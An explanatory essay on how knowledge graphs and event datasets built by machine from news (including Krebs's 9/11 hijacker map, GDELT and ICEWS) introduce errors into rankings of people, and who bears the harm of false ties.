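# Knowledge graphs built by machine from news and open text for intelligence analysts: how reliable they are and who bears the errors

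## How text becomes a network of people and organisations

A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are the entities a text names (people, organisations, places and things) and whose edges are the relations, or ties, that the text states between them, such as a membership, a marriage or a meeting. Police and intelligence analysts have long drawn such networks by hand from reports, wiretaps and newspapers. Software now does much of this work, using news articles, court files and other public text, the raw material of what intelligence services call open-source intelligence. The graphs it produces are far too large for anyone to check line by line.

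An analyst who opens such a graph first wants to know who has dealings with whom. The pattern of ties may also show groups of people with many ties among themselves and few to anyone else, which could turn out to be cells, factions or simply families. Very often the analyst also wants to rank people and organisations by importance. That ranking is the main goal of *From low resource information extraction to identifying influential nodes in knowledge graphs* (Cai, Simek and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the MIT Lincoln Laboratory with US Defense Department funding. The system it describes takes in intelligence reports and produces a list of the most important people and organisations. Social scientists who study elites or political movements want much the same thing.

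The ranking deserves particular suspicion because it depends on every tie, so a false tie can mislead even people who use the ranking without looking at that tie.

### From a sentence to a ranked list

A news report might include this invented sentence: "Ilse Varnholt, a director of Harrowmere Shipping, met the customs inspector Tomas Eddrup in Rotterdam on Tuesday, and she has denied paying him."

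A program starts by finding the names and sorting them into types. Here it should find two people, one organisation and one place. Early systems did this with capital letters and word lists. In the mid-2000s, the European Commission's research centre ran a system called NewsExplorer over some 15,000 news articles a day. Pouliquen, Steinberger and colleagues report in *Building and Displaying Name Relations using Automatic Unsupervised Analysis of Newspaper Articles* that it accepted a string as a person's name if the string was already in its database, began with a common first name, or stood beside a trigger word such as "president". Intelligence analysts tend to want finer types than "person", such as trafficker or cartel member. Cai and colleagues point out that the wanted types keep changing, so there are rarely many labelled examples for a program to learn from. A fine-grained recogniser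 might correctly label Varnholt an executive, or wrongly label her a smuggler.

The next step, entity resolution, is deciding which mentions refer to the same real person or organisation. Within the sentence, "she" is Varnholt and "him" is Eddrup. Matching mentions across documents is harder, since a court file may list "I. Varnholt" and a company register her married name, and a wrong decision merges two people or splits one. Many older tools could not resolve even pronouns. *SPIDER* (Addepalli, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which describes a prototype for US Army analysts, gives the example of a report in which a group of soldiers leaves a bunker and "they" return the next morning. Tools then in use would show "the group of soldiers" and "they" as separate entities and leave the analyst to link them.

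The program can now extract triples, each made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. The invented sentence yields (Ilse Varnholt, director of, Harrowmere Shipping) and (Ilse Varnholt, met, Tomas Eddrup). One way to extract triples is to have the program write candidate statements and test them against the text. Given a sentence about the former German chancellor and her husband, the simplest method that Cai and colleagues tried pairs the two names, forms the statement "Angela Merkel is the spouse of Joachim Sauer", and has a language model estimate the probability that the original sentence implies it. The program accepts the tie if the probability is 0.8 or higher. Someone chose that threshold, and a lower one would let in more true ties but also more false ones.

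Large language models can extract this network more directly. *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced GraphRAG, a widely known method that splits documents into chunks and prompts a model to list the entities in each chunk and the relationships between them, with a short description of each. Longer chunks need fewer calls to the model and so cost less, but the model misses more of what appears near the beginning, so the graph may omit a relationship that a document mentions only once, early on.

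Designers also have to decide whether to fix the list of relations in advance. Bian's (2025) survey, *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction*, contrasts schema-based extraction, which keeps the graph consistent, with schema-free extraction, which can pick up relations nobody anticipated. If the schema has "employee of" but no "director of", Varnholt's tie to the company will be mislabelled or lost. Without a schema, "director of", "sits on the board of" and "board member at" may enter the graph as three different relations.

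The end of the sentence contains every word needed for the triple (Ilse Varnholt, paid, Tomas Eddrup), but it reports only that she denies paying him. A bare triple has no slot for a denial, or for "on Tuesday". Designers can attach such details to an edge as extra properties, but they have to anticipate the need for them.

Adding the triples to the graph is mostly routine. The system looks up each entity, creates a node if none exists, and draws the edge. It should also store provenance at this step, the record of which source and passage each edge came from. Without it, an edge based on a court judgment looks the same as one based on an anonymous blog. Finally, a ranking algorithm scores the nodes, and the analyst receives the top five or top twenty.

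Errors at one stage carry into the next, and Bian lists this build-up among the lasting weaknesses of traditional systems. If finding names, resolving them and labelling the relation are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, only about 73% of triples come out right. A language model that does everything in one pass has fewer handovers where it can fail, but it also leaves fewer intermediate results for anyone to inspect.

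### Stated, co-occurring and inferred ties

The two triples above are stated ties, meaning that a source states the relation outright. Many of the ties that analysts and researchers have worked with are weaker. Co-occurrence means two names appear in the same sentence or article, and many systems count that as a tie. Leaving Rotterdam aside, the invented sentence names two people and a company, so co-occurrence produces three ties, one for each pair. One of them joins Eddrup to Harrowmere Shipping, a relation the sentence does not assert. None of the three has a label describing the relation. Addepalli and colleagues make the same complaint about older tools, using a sentence about cholera spreading along a river in eastern Baghdad. Those tools would connect the outbreak, the river and the district, but the analyst would still have to read the sentence to find out how they are related.

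A network of co-occurrences is not a knowledge graph in the strict sense, although the two look identical on a screen. Traag, Reinanda and van Klinken (2014), in *Structure of a media co-occurrence network*, built two such networks by linking people named in the same sentence, one from Indonesian political news and one from two years of the *New York Times*. They note that two people might appear together because they collaborate or because they are running against each other, and that the network does not show whether they are close friends or enemies, or have ever met.

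Linking everyone named in the same article, rather than the same sentence, makes the problem worse because an article that names ten people produces 45 ties. *Co-occurrence Network of Reuters News* (2007) used this method and produced a network of 5,249 people and 7,528 ties. The paper notes that five people named together in one story look the same in the network as five people named in pairs across separate stories, though the two situations are probably very different.

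Co-occurrence also reflects how journalists write as much as how people are connected. In the *New York Times* data of Traag and colleagues, the average person appeared with about 22 others, roughly twice each. When they shuffled the names at random among the sentences, the average person appeared with about 45 others, barely more than once each. Newspapers keep putting the same people together, and the people with the most ties took a disproportionate share of the repeats. NewsExplorer had a similar problem. Its raw counts for Javier Solana, then Secretary-General of the Council of the European Union, put George W. Bush, Jacques Chirac, Yasser Arafat and Kofi Annan at the top, names that were in the news with nearly everyone. Pouliquen and colleagues then reduced the weight of very frequent names, and Solana's spokesperson and assistant rose to the top instead. This improved the ranking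 but left the ties without labels. One of the system's maps, on the assassination of the former Lebanese prime minister Rafik Hariri, has a line between the investigator whom the United Nations appointed and a man who was then a suspect. A reader who knows the case understands the line at once, but a ranking algorithm treats it like any other.

An inferred tie is one that no source states but that software or an analyst has concluded exists. For example, because Eddrup met a director of Harrowmere Shipping, an analyst might infer that he has dealings with the company. Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues (2016), in *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks*, studied this kind of reasoning on an Italian mafia case with 182 people. Researchers had built that network by closely reading judicial documents, not by machine, but the method works on any network. The simplest version counts how many contacts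 two people share, and a high count suggests a missing tie between them. When the team went back to the case documents, most of the predicted pairs looked like people who had probably taken part in crimes together.

They present these predictions as leads for the police to investigate, which seems right. They also observe that criminal proceedings have safeguards against wrong accusations but few remedies for missing information, which is a good reason to look for it. The argument holds less well outside a courtroom. An inferred tie in an analyst's graph may never come before a judge, and if the software draws it with the same solid line as a stated tie, the next user cannot tell that it began as a guess.

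### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how well a program extracts ties, researchers compare its output with a ground truth, a network that people have checked. Suppose a set of articles states ten ties. A program extracts eight, of which six are right. It has six true positives, two false positives (ties it made up) and four false negatives (ties it missed). Precision is the share of extracted ties that are correct, and recall is the share of true ties that the program extracted. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In the standard form, which *From "Strings" to "Things" for Personal Knowledge Graphs* (2026) applies to triples:

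- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 6/8 = 75%
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 6/10 = 60%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67%

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays low when either precision or recall is low. A program that extracted only one of ten ties, and got it right, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. The ordinary average of those figures is 55%, while the F1 is 18%.

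Different ways of finding ties make different kinds of error. Pouliquen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of methods for identifying who attended the same meetings, in which co-occurrence had good recall but poor precision and hand-written language rules had the reverse. Writing the rules for one type of relation in one language also took a programmer one to three weeks, which helps explain why co-occurrence was used in a system covering more than a dozen languages.

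An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct match. Cai, McQuade and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction Across Entire Books to Reconstruct Community Networks*, accept a triple only if all three parts match the ground truth. Looser rules give higher scores. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) tested seven small open models with a basic prompt, and the best scored 0.58 when partial matches counted and 0.49 when they did not. The weakest scored 0.06 and 0.04. None of the seven had more than 27 billion parameters, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, but they show how much accuracy depends on which model a toolmaker installs.

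Errors in the ground truth can also lower a system's score. NewsExplorer's precision never rose above 9% when measured against links between people's Wikipedia pages, but some real relationships were missing from those links. The page of the European Commission's president, for example, did not link to the other commissioners, so every correct tie between the president and a commissioner counted as an error.

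And F1 gives precision and recall the same weight. A person whom a false tie joins to a bribery case would not.

### Who counts as central

A central actor is an entity that scores high on some measure of position in the network. Four measures are in common use.

Degree is the number of ties a node has. Closeness is higher when a node can reach all the others in fewer steps on average. Betweenness measures brokerage by counting the pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through the node, with fractional credit where several paths are equally short. Eigenvector centrality scores a node by the scores of its neighbours, so a tie to a well-connected person counts for more than a tie to a poorly connected one.

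A network of six people can show how fragile these scores can be. A, B and C all know one another, and so do D, E and F. The only tie between the two groups runs from C to D. C is therefore on the path between six pairs (A and B, each with D, E and F), which gives it a betweenness of 6. D likewise has a betweenness of 6, and the other four people have 0. An analyst would correctly identify C and D as the brokers, and the other three measures give the same result.

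If the software adds one false tie, between A and E, the groups have two bridges between them. A then lies on the only shortest path from B to E, and on one of two equally short paths for each of the pairs B–F and C–E, giving A a total of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. C, D and E also total 2.

| | C and D | A and E | B and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness, true network | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Betweenness with the false tie | 2 | 2 | 0 |
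| Degree, true network | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Degree with the false tie | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average steps to the others, true network | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average steps with the false tie | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Two brokers and two bystanders now have the same scores. Swapping A with C and E with D leaves the faulty network with exactly the same ties, so no measure that uses only the pattern of ties can distinguish A from C or E from D.

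The extraction was excellent by the usual measure. It found all seven true ties and added one false one, for an F1 of 93%. But F1 doesn't show which errors matter. If the program's only error had been to miss one tie, its F1 would have been 92% whichever tie it missed. Missing the tie between A and B would have left C and D with the highest betweenness, at 7 and 6. Missing the tie between C and D would have split the network in two and reduced everyone's betweenness to 0. A network of six people is an extreme case. In larger networks, Cai, Simek and colleagues found that the damage varies a good deal with the shape of the network.

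In a case like this, as in real ones, it helps to ask who made the error, who could have caught it, and who was harmed by it. Suppose the tie between A and E came from a sentence like the one about Varnholt, a denial that the program recorded as a payment. The program made the error, though in a sense so did whoever designed it with no way to record a denial. Any analyst who opened the source sentence could have caught it, provided the graph had kept the provenance and the analyst had a reason to look, which a tidy ranking rarely gives. The analyst may lose some time, but A and E bear the rest of the harm, perhaps without ever learning that the list exists.

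## The September 11 hijackers: a network drawn by hand from newspapers

Valdis Krebs ran a consultancy that mapped working relationships inside companies. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he tried to map the relationships among the 19 men who had hijacked four airliners, using newspaper reports. He published the map in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells* (Krebs, 2002), and researchers still use it.

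Krebs read the news stories himself, decided what counted as a tie and entered each one by hand. Software only arranged the drawing and calculated the scores, so it could not have misread a story. The ranking still changed from one version of the map to the next, for reasons that better text extraction would not remove.

### What counted as a tie

Krebs relied mainly on the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal*, *Washington Post* and *Los Angeles Times*. He started after seeing a chart of the hijackers' connections on the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s website. The *Washington Post* then published a fuller chart. In December, US prosecutors released the most detailed account in their indictment of Zacarias Moussaoui, an alleged conspirator. Between the second and sixth weeks after the attacks, Krebs found about one new person or tie a day.

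He also searched for the names on Google, but distrusted anything the big newspapers had not reported. But several press stories about a terrorist cell in Detroit, which appeared "with great fanfare", proved false within a week, and this made him warier about adding anyone. A program reading the same papers might have added the Detroit cell on the first day, and would then have needed a way to remove it.

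Krebs graded ties by how much time two people had spent together. He drew the thickest line between people who had lived together or attended the same school or training. He drew a medium line between those who had travelled together or attended the same meetings, and a thin one for a financial transaction or an occasional meeting.

The thickness of a line therefore showed how close two people were, not how good the evidence was. Police analysts had long used "strong" to mean that a second independent source had confirmed a link. Sparrow (1991) explains this in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence*, a paper that guided Krebs, and adds that police charts could show unconfirmed relationships as dotted lines. Krebs's grades had no equivalent. His degree scores also ignored thickness, so a shared flat and a single money transfer each counted as one tie.

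### From 19 people to 62

Krebs first mapped the 19 hijackers using only their older ties, formed by living or learning together. Of the 171 pairs, 27 had a tie. Many men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. Mohamed Atta, whom everyone soon regarded as the ringleader, was not especially central, since eight of the others had a shorter average distance to the rest of the group.

Krebs then added six ties from documented meetings, including one in Las Vegas. These moved Atta from joint ninth to joint first with Nawaf Alhazmi. Krebs reports that the average distance between hijackers fell from 4.75 steps to 2.79. The individual averages in the same tables give about 3.5 and 2.6, a much smaller fall, and he does not explain the discrepancy.

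Next he added the hijackers' direct contacts, which brought the map to 37 people. Atta now had the most ties, 15, and the highest closeness, but Alhazmi scored slightly higher on betweenness, which measures brokerage. Krebs wrote that the scores "do not necessarily confirm" Atta's status as leader.

A few months later, Krebs published a second version in *Uncloaking Terrorist Networks* that also included indirect associates, for a total of 62 people. This time Atta came first on all three measures, with more than twice the betweenness of anyone else, and Krebs wrote that the scores "support his leader status".

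| | 19 hijackers | The same 19, with meetings | 37 people | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties, each counted once | 27 | 33 | 85 | about 150 |
| Share of possible ties | 16% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Atta's rank on closeness | joint 9th | joint 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Atta's rank on betweenness | not given | not given | 2nd | 1st |
| Alhazmi's rank on betweenness | not given | not given | 1st | 4th |

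Moussaoui's scores changed even more. He had two ties and a betweenness of zero in the 37-person map, but eight ties in the 62-person map, where he ranked third, ahead of every hijacker except Atta. His scores rose because Krebs had included more people and had more reporting to draw on, not because Moussaoui had become a broker in the meantime.

Both papers warn that one new conspirator or one newly discovered tie can change who ranks highest. Newspaper readers saw the more confident conclusion. Connor's column in the *Independent*, *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, quoted the second paper's statement that the scores supported Atta's leadership.

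### Sparrow's three problems

Malcolm Sparrow, of Harvard's Kennedy School, was enthusiastic about these methods. In 1991 he thought police forces had large amounts of data about who knew whom and made very little use of it. He also warned that criminal networks broke assumptions that the existing techniques depended on, and Krebs ran into three of the problems Sparrow described.

The most obvious problem was incomplete data. Sparrow expected the gaps to be systematic, because they would depend on investigators' methods and hunches. Krebs also worried that the authorities were withholding information and might be releasing false information to mislead the enemy. Missing ties also weaken his best-known conclusion, that the hijackers traded efficiency for secrecy by keeping their network sparse. Osama bin Laden gave this some support when he said on a videotape that the men trained to fly did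 not know the others. But a network also looks sparse when reporters have found only some of the ties. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) cites research showing that covert networks in general are neither sparser nor denser than other social networks.

Criminal networks also have unclear boundaries. A criminal has relatives, neighbours and business partners, and may deal with several criminal groups, so there is no obvious rule for whom to include. Sparrow concluded that this made measures of the whole network, such as the share of possible ties that exist, "almost meaningless", and made closeness arbitrary. Krebs's figures support this. The share of possible ties fell from 19% to 13% to 8% as he included more people, although the plot was over and the 19 hijackers at its centre were dead.

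The third problem is that ties change. Sparrow wanted analysts to date relationships and treat them as strengthening and fading over time. Krebs described the ties created by meetings as temporary shortcuts that went dormant afterwards. But he calculated his scores from a single network that included both an old school friendship and a brief meeting in Las Vegas, as if all the ties had been active at once.

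*The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) covers a better-documented case that suggests what such a picture hides. It uses dated phone calls and meetings from a two-year Italian investigation of 128 people in a drug trafficking network. Police arrested one of the network's main traffickers in mid-2009 and kept watching the rest. His wife and two sons, who had been active in the business, lost their prominence. That October, the nephew of another leading trafficker began helping to arrange purchases and resale. Sixteen people stayed fairly central throughout, but only four of them had high status in the group. The others organised day-to-day work, which is a reason to be careful about reading "central" as "leader" in Krebs's map or any other.

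### Watched people gain ties

In 1991 the usual police method was to count each person's known associates and put whoever had the most at the centre of the chart. Sparrow objected that the result depends on "who you know most about". The agency then watches the person at the centre most closely, learns of more associates, and finds its first impression confirmed.

Januar and colleagues call the resulting pattern of missing ties a "spotlight" effect. Investigators have limited time, so they follow the people they already think important and do not check ties among the others. As a result, the gaps cluster around particular people. On a finished map, two people who never met look the same as two people whose relationship nobody examined. The harm comes when an analyst or a program treats every unrecorded tie as absent.

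Krebs's map was vulnerable to this from the start. He wrote that after a month of investigation it was "common knowledge" that Atta led the plot. Investigators and journalists therefore had far more reason to trace Atta's flatmates, classmates and travel in detail than to do the same for Majed Moqed, a hijacker with a single tie in the 37-person map. Atta was the leader and may have had the most contacts, but his high score is not independent evidence of either, because the belief that he was in charge helped to produce the data.

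Who appears to lead a network can also depend on how the data were collected. *The Complexity of Crime Network Data* compares police intelligence, surveillance records and records of joint offending for one gang, and finds that the same people rank differently depending on the dataset. The intelligence-based network differed substantially from the other two, which is a problem because police base decisions on intelligence assessments.

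Researchers disagree about how much missing data matters. Catlin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which centrality scores remained fairly reliable, especially when errors were few or the gaps mostly affected minor figures. They also added possible ties at random between people already in the network, and concluded that their ranking method remains useful when data are incomplete. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, reached a more pessimistic result. They hid a random share of the members of four criminal networks, including a London gang and the Madrid train bombers, and measured how well removing the top-ranked people would break up the network. With 20% of the data missing, the leading ranking methods could do much worse.

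The second test seems closer to Krebs's situation, because his map grew from 37 people to 62. Both tests place errors at random, though, so neither fully captures how real gaps depend on whom people were paying attention to.

Automated extraction has the same problem. Software can process far more news stories than Krebs could, but reporters still chose whom to write about, and the software may count a much-covered person's ties more thoroughly than he did.

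### Starting from the guilty

Krebs built every version of the map outwards from 19 names that investigators had already made public. This is a sensible way to explain a plot, but it cannot show that the method would have found the plot in August 2001, when nobody had the list.

A fair test would start with what the agencies knew at the time and include everyone their suspects had dealt with, most of them innocent. If a suspect has 50 contacts and each of them has 50 others, up to 2,550 people lie within two steps. The method would have to pick the hijackers out of that crowd, which Krebs's map almost entirely omits.

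The agencies did have somewhere to start. According to the US broadcaster PBS, Malaysian agents secretly photographed Alhazmi and another future hijacker, Khalid Almihdhar, at a meeting of al-Qaeda operatives in January 2000 and passed the pictures to the CIA. The CIA did not tell the FBI until August 2001 that Alhazmi was in the United States. The Los Angeles Times, in *Haunted by Years of Missed Warnings*, reported that the FBI then made only a routine attempt to find the two men the CIA had flagged. Both later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

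Alhazmi had the highest betweenness in the 37-person map, but that score used ties that came to light after the attacks, so it does not show that the calculation would have singled him out beforehand. The failures before the attacks were in sharing his name, which was already known, and in searching for him, and a centrality score would not have fixed either.

Krebs wrote that network analysis was more successful for prosecuting crimes than for preventing them. Most later research hasn't tested prevention either. *Social Network Analysis and Law Enforcement*, a book on police use of the method, describes the research as largely confined to past networks, often studied years after they had operated.

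The case for using it in an investigation is stronger. Once police have a suspect, phone, bank, travel and rental records can show whom to look at next. Krebs recommended mapping each suspect's contacts, seeing where they overlapped, and pooling what different agencies held, since he kept finding news reports of one agency having information that another needed. At this stage a wrong tie may waste only a few hours, if someone checks it before acting. Krebs also warned against "guilt by association", because a tie to a terrorist is a reason to investigate someone but does not prove guilt.

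The *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021), British police guidance from the office of the elected West Midlands police and crime commissioner, makes a similar distinction. In its example, suspect A has a tie to B, who has a tie to C. Both B and C may interest investigators, but investigators should require additional evidence before treating C as an associate of A.

Direct ties can mislead too. Lotfi Raissi, an Algerian-born pilot living in Britain, appears in both of Krebs's maps with five ties. In the 37-person version, he has more ties than 12 of the 19 hijackers. CBS News reported in *Accused 9/11 Pilot Can Claim Compensation* that Britain had held Raissi in a high-security prison for nearly five months, on a US warrant accusing him of training the hijackers, until a British judge refused to extradite him. The British government agreed in 2010 to pay him compensation, according to JURIST's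 *UK government to compensate pilot wrongly detained after 9/11* (2010).

The US accusation put Raissi in prison, not Krebs's map, and a court caught the error. But the map showed contacts reported during a criminal investigation as plain ties, and it did not distinguish an accused man from a proven accomplice. The second version still included Raissi, although he was out of prison by the time it appeared. The research catalogue Netzschleuder (2020) now distributes the 62-person network with people's names but without the strengths of their ties. In this data, each hijacker has a number for his flight, and everyone else has the number 4.

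## GDELT and ICEWS: recording the world's events from news by machine

GDELT and ICEWS have used software to try to record political events worldwide from news reports. Both projects are far larger than the map of a single plot that Krebs spent weeks compiling from newspapers. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, has covered the news since 2013 and adds records every 15 minutes. ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and ran until 2023.

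GDELT and ICEWS mainly produce lists of events, which are not strictly knowledge graphs. But most events link two parties, and users have turned the records into networks, maps and trend lines. Researchers have also checked many of the records against the news stories they came from.

### Who did what to whom

The classic event coder splits a sentence into subject, verb and object, and matches them against its dictionaries of actors and actions. *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang, Kennedy and colleagues, *Science*, 2016) gives the example of a sentence in which John Kerry, then US secretary of state, complains about Russia's support for the Syrian leader Bashar al-Assad. The program would record that the US government disapproved of the Russian government, but would leave out that the complaint was about Syria.

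The actions come from a fixed list called CAMEO, which has 20 broad categories, such as protest, and about 300 finer ones. Lockheed Martin, the defence company that maintained ICEWS, calls the result an event triple once a date and a place are added. The company says its software extracted over 25 million events from more than 45 million news stories in four languages, "with an accuracy of greater than 80 percent".

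The US government used ICEWS to anticipate crises, and academics used a public version. Schrodt (2023), in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology*, notes that only the government's version included the source texts, so an academic who found a strange event in the public data could not open the article it came from. The public data stop in March 2023, when the POLECAT dataset replaced them. Instead of the dictionaries, POLECAT uses language models trained on a few hundred examples of each kind of event, and it reads whole passages rather than single sentences. Schrodt, who helped to develop it, said it still produced too many false positives.

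Kalev Leetaru created GDELT, with support from Google's Jigsaw unit. Anyone can download the data for free. Journalists use it, and researchers have used it to track wildlife crime and the rise in hate speech after the Brexit vote. In spring 2026, the project's blog posts were largely experiments with Google's Gemini models (GDELT Project, 2026). GDELT was still publishing that autumn.

### A knowledge graph without ties

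GDELT's second product, the Global Knowledge Graph, has one record per article. The record lists the people, organisations and places the software found, along with themes and a score for how positive or negative the wording is. It does not show how the people, organisations and places are related. For the invented article about Ilse Varnholt, it would list her, Tomas Eddrup, Harrowmere Shipping and Rotterdam, but would not show that she is a director of the company.

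Anyone who wants a network therefore has to build a co-occurrence network by linking names that appear in the same article. The GDELT Project's *GDELT Global Knowledge Graph* (2013), the post that launched the product, suggested building "influencer networks" of people and organisations this way. A year later, the GDELT Project's *Introducing GKG 2.0* (2014) acknowledged that an article might mention Barack Obama, John Kerry, Vladimir Putin, two countries and two job titles, and that users of the original version could not tell who held which job. The new version added each name's position in the text so that users could guess from closeness, since "Secretary of State" would probably appear nearer to Kerry than to Putin. The post reports that pilot tests went well but gives no figures. Closeness is a reasonable clue to someone's job but a poor clue to whether one person paid another, because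 the two names are just as close in a denial as in a confession.

The names GDELT extracts are unreliable. When the GDELT Project released a list of every personal name it had extracted from 2015 to 2019, it warned users to expect "plenty of errors". The extraction software is not public, so Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, wrote a substitute from the published documentation and ran it on 193,550 English articles that GDELT had already processed. The two programs' lists agreed with an F1 of 0.65 for people and 0.42 for organisations. Some articles had probably changed since GDELT processed them. Where the title and length still matched, agreement rose to 0.75 for people and 0.48 for organisations.

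These scores measure agreement between two programs, and neither program's output is a ground truth. Even so, anyone who ranks organisations by centrality could start from a very different set of nodes depending on which program made the lists.

GDELT links to each article, which is better provenance than the public version of ICEWS offered, but links stop working over time. Of the 577,221 web addresses that Klimin tried, 311,455 no longer yielded a usable article.

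### The 2016 test

Wang and colleagues compared both systems' counts of protests in Latin America with a hand-coded set that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, had compiled from local and international news. If the systems were detecting the same protests, the counts should have risen and fallen together even if the totals differed. On a scale where 1 means the counts move in step and 0 means they are unrelated, GDELT's correlation with the hand-coded set was 0.22 and ICEWS's was 0.23. The two automated systems agreed slightly better with each other, at 0.32.

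The results differ partly because the projects had different purposes. ICEWS was meant to capture dealings between states and other large actors, while MITRE's coders looked for local protests. But a researcher who downloaded "protests in Brazil" from each would have expected the results to match more closely.

The team then took 431,549 GDELT protest records and retrieved the articles for the 344,481 that had a valid link. They removed repeats, old events and articles with the wrong keywords, which left 113,932 records. Only 49.5% of these referred to actual protests. The study reports that 21% of the linked records indicated a true protest, but the counts in its main text give about 16%.

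Many of the discarded records were repeats of real protests, so neither figure means that four out of five protests in GDELT never happened. GDELT had many repeats, which inflate the count, and many misclassified records, which show protests where there were none. A later assessment that Klimin cites found that about 55% of the event database's key fields were accurate and about 20% of its records were redundant.

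ICEWS did much better on this part of the test. About 80% of its keyword-filtered records were protests, close to Lockheed Martin's own figure, and repeats made up less than a fifth. Yet its counts tracked the hand-coded set no better than GDELT's. Even if most of the protests a system records are real, it can still miss a large share of those that took place.

### Kidnappings in Nigeria

On 14 April 2014 the insurgent group Boko Haram abducted 276 girls from a school in Chibok, in north-eastern Nigeria. In the following weeks FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's data journalism site, published two articles that used GDELT to put the crime in context. According to the first, there were 2,285 kidnappings in Nigeria in four months, 151 of them on the day of the Chibok abduction. OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* (2014) explains that GDELT held 151 reports of one abduction.

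GDELT's maintainers knew the data best and could have caught the mistake, but the GDELT Project recommended the first article to readers as a "great timeline analysis" in *FiveThirtyEight Explores Nigerian Kidnapping Trends Using GDELT* (2014).

The second article, on 13 May, mapped the supposed kidnappings over several decades. Erin Simpson, a social scientist who had worked closely with GDELT's users, objected on Twitter the same day that the data counted news stories, whose number had grown exponentially. FiveThirtyEight then attached a long correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprinted. The editors accepted that they should have written "media reports of kidnappings", and that they should not have presented even those as a trend without adjusting for the growth of news.

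They also admitted that the map put some kidnappings in the wrong place. When a report gave no location within Nigeria, GDELT placed the kidnapping at the centre of the country, in Kaduna state. This made Kaduna look like one of the worst places for kidnapping. Kaduna did have violence, but rarely on the scale of Borno, where Chibok is.

GDELT tries to remove duplicates, but FiveThirtyEight's editors noted that this can fail when reports conflict. In the Chibok case, the reported number of girls changed within a month from more than 100 to 200, then 130, 234 and finally 276.

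An outside expert caught the error within hours of the second article, because the article was public and the claim was startling. The error damaged FiveThirtyEight's reputation and left its readers misinformed for some days. The map named nobody, so no individual suffered.

### Repetition as confirmation, coverage as growth

The same mechanism does more harm in a network of named people. If fifty papers print one news agency's story, the Global Knowledge Graph may hold fifty records with the same pair of names. A user who weights ties by the number of articles will then see a strong tie backed by fifty sources, although perhaps only one reporter spoke to anyone. The user can therefore mistake the article count for the independent confirmation that Sparrow's police analysts wanted for a strong link.

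Wang and colleagues note that neither GDELT nor ICEWS was designed to remove repeated events, and that researchers have sometimes used repeats to show how significant an event was. That use is fair as long as nobody also treats the number of repeats as evidence that the story is true.

Changes in coverage make event counts hard to compare over time. GDELT has kept adding sources, and Wang and colleagues complain that how it does so has not been entirely transparent, which makes a spike hard to interpret. Counts can also fall because coverage is lost. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, describes an outage that left the Global Knowledge Graph empty from 14 June to 2 July 2025. As a result, the University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database, which relies on GDELT, identified fewer incidents for those weeks. Someone who did not know about the outage might have concluded that cyberattacks had declined.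 Klimin later rebuilt part of the gap from web archives, but recovered only about 14% of the expected number of records.

Defenders of event data reply that nobody should rely on single records, and that trends are sound once users have cleaned the data. The 2016 study gives this some support. The systems agreed more on weekly or monthly counts than on daily ones, and more on countries that the Western press covers often. Both GDELT and ICEWS also captured the surge of protests in Venezuela in early 2014. So the trends are most useful for large changes in well-reported places. Dividing by the total number of reports, as FiveThirtyEight did in an update to its first article, corrects for the general growth of news but not for editors' new interest in kidnapping after Chibok.

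Removing duplicates works up to a point, but it is laborious. For *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a study of news about the Colombian conflict, people first labelled a sample by hand and found that 734 articles, 24% of the sample, covered just 189 events. The team then trained a program to judge whether two articles described the same event, using clues such as the number of days between the reported dates, and looked for groups in which every article matched all the others. This removed 27% of the full collection. The method depends on reports agreeing on details, so a case like Chibok remains difficult.

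Filtering can also remove real events. *MIRAI* (2024), which uses GDELT to test how well language models forecast events, keeps only events dated the same day as the article. This removes anniversaries and old stories, but also anything journalists learned of a day late. *MIRAI* also counts how many distinct news sources discussed each event, and drops CAMEO's most detailed categories as too error-prone.

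Even a well-cleaned trend is little help to an analyst who wants to know whether two people met. Errors can partly cancel out across the 10,000 records behind a trend, but a link between two people may rest on a single record. Schrodt recommends comparing several independently built datasets, as hurricane forecasters compare models. This is good advice for trends, though datasets that draw on the same agency stories can share the same errors.

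### Language models as event coders

Recent tests show that language models interpret sentences far more flexibly than dictionary-based systems do, but also have a new weakness. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 1,033 texts in which the two parties were already marked. The models had to choose among 15 kinds of action, some of which differ only in whether the act has happened yet. A dissident who announces a hunger strike is making a threat, one who carries it out is protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations is yielding.

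Given only the names of the actions, the models had an average F1 of 0.46, the same as an older dictionary program. Adding definitions, examples and rules for hard cases raised it to 0.63. A specialised system that tests hand-written statements against the text reached 0.82. The team then reversed the order of the entries in the instructions, changing nothing else. Accuracy hardly moved, so someone checking only the overall score would not have noticed that 21% of the records now described a different action.

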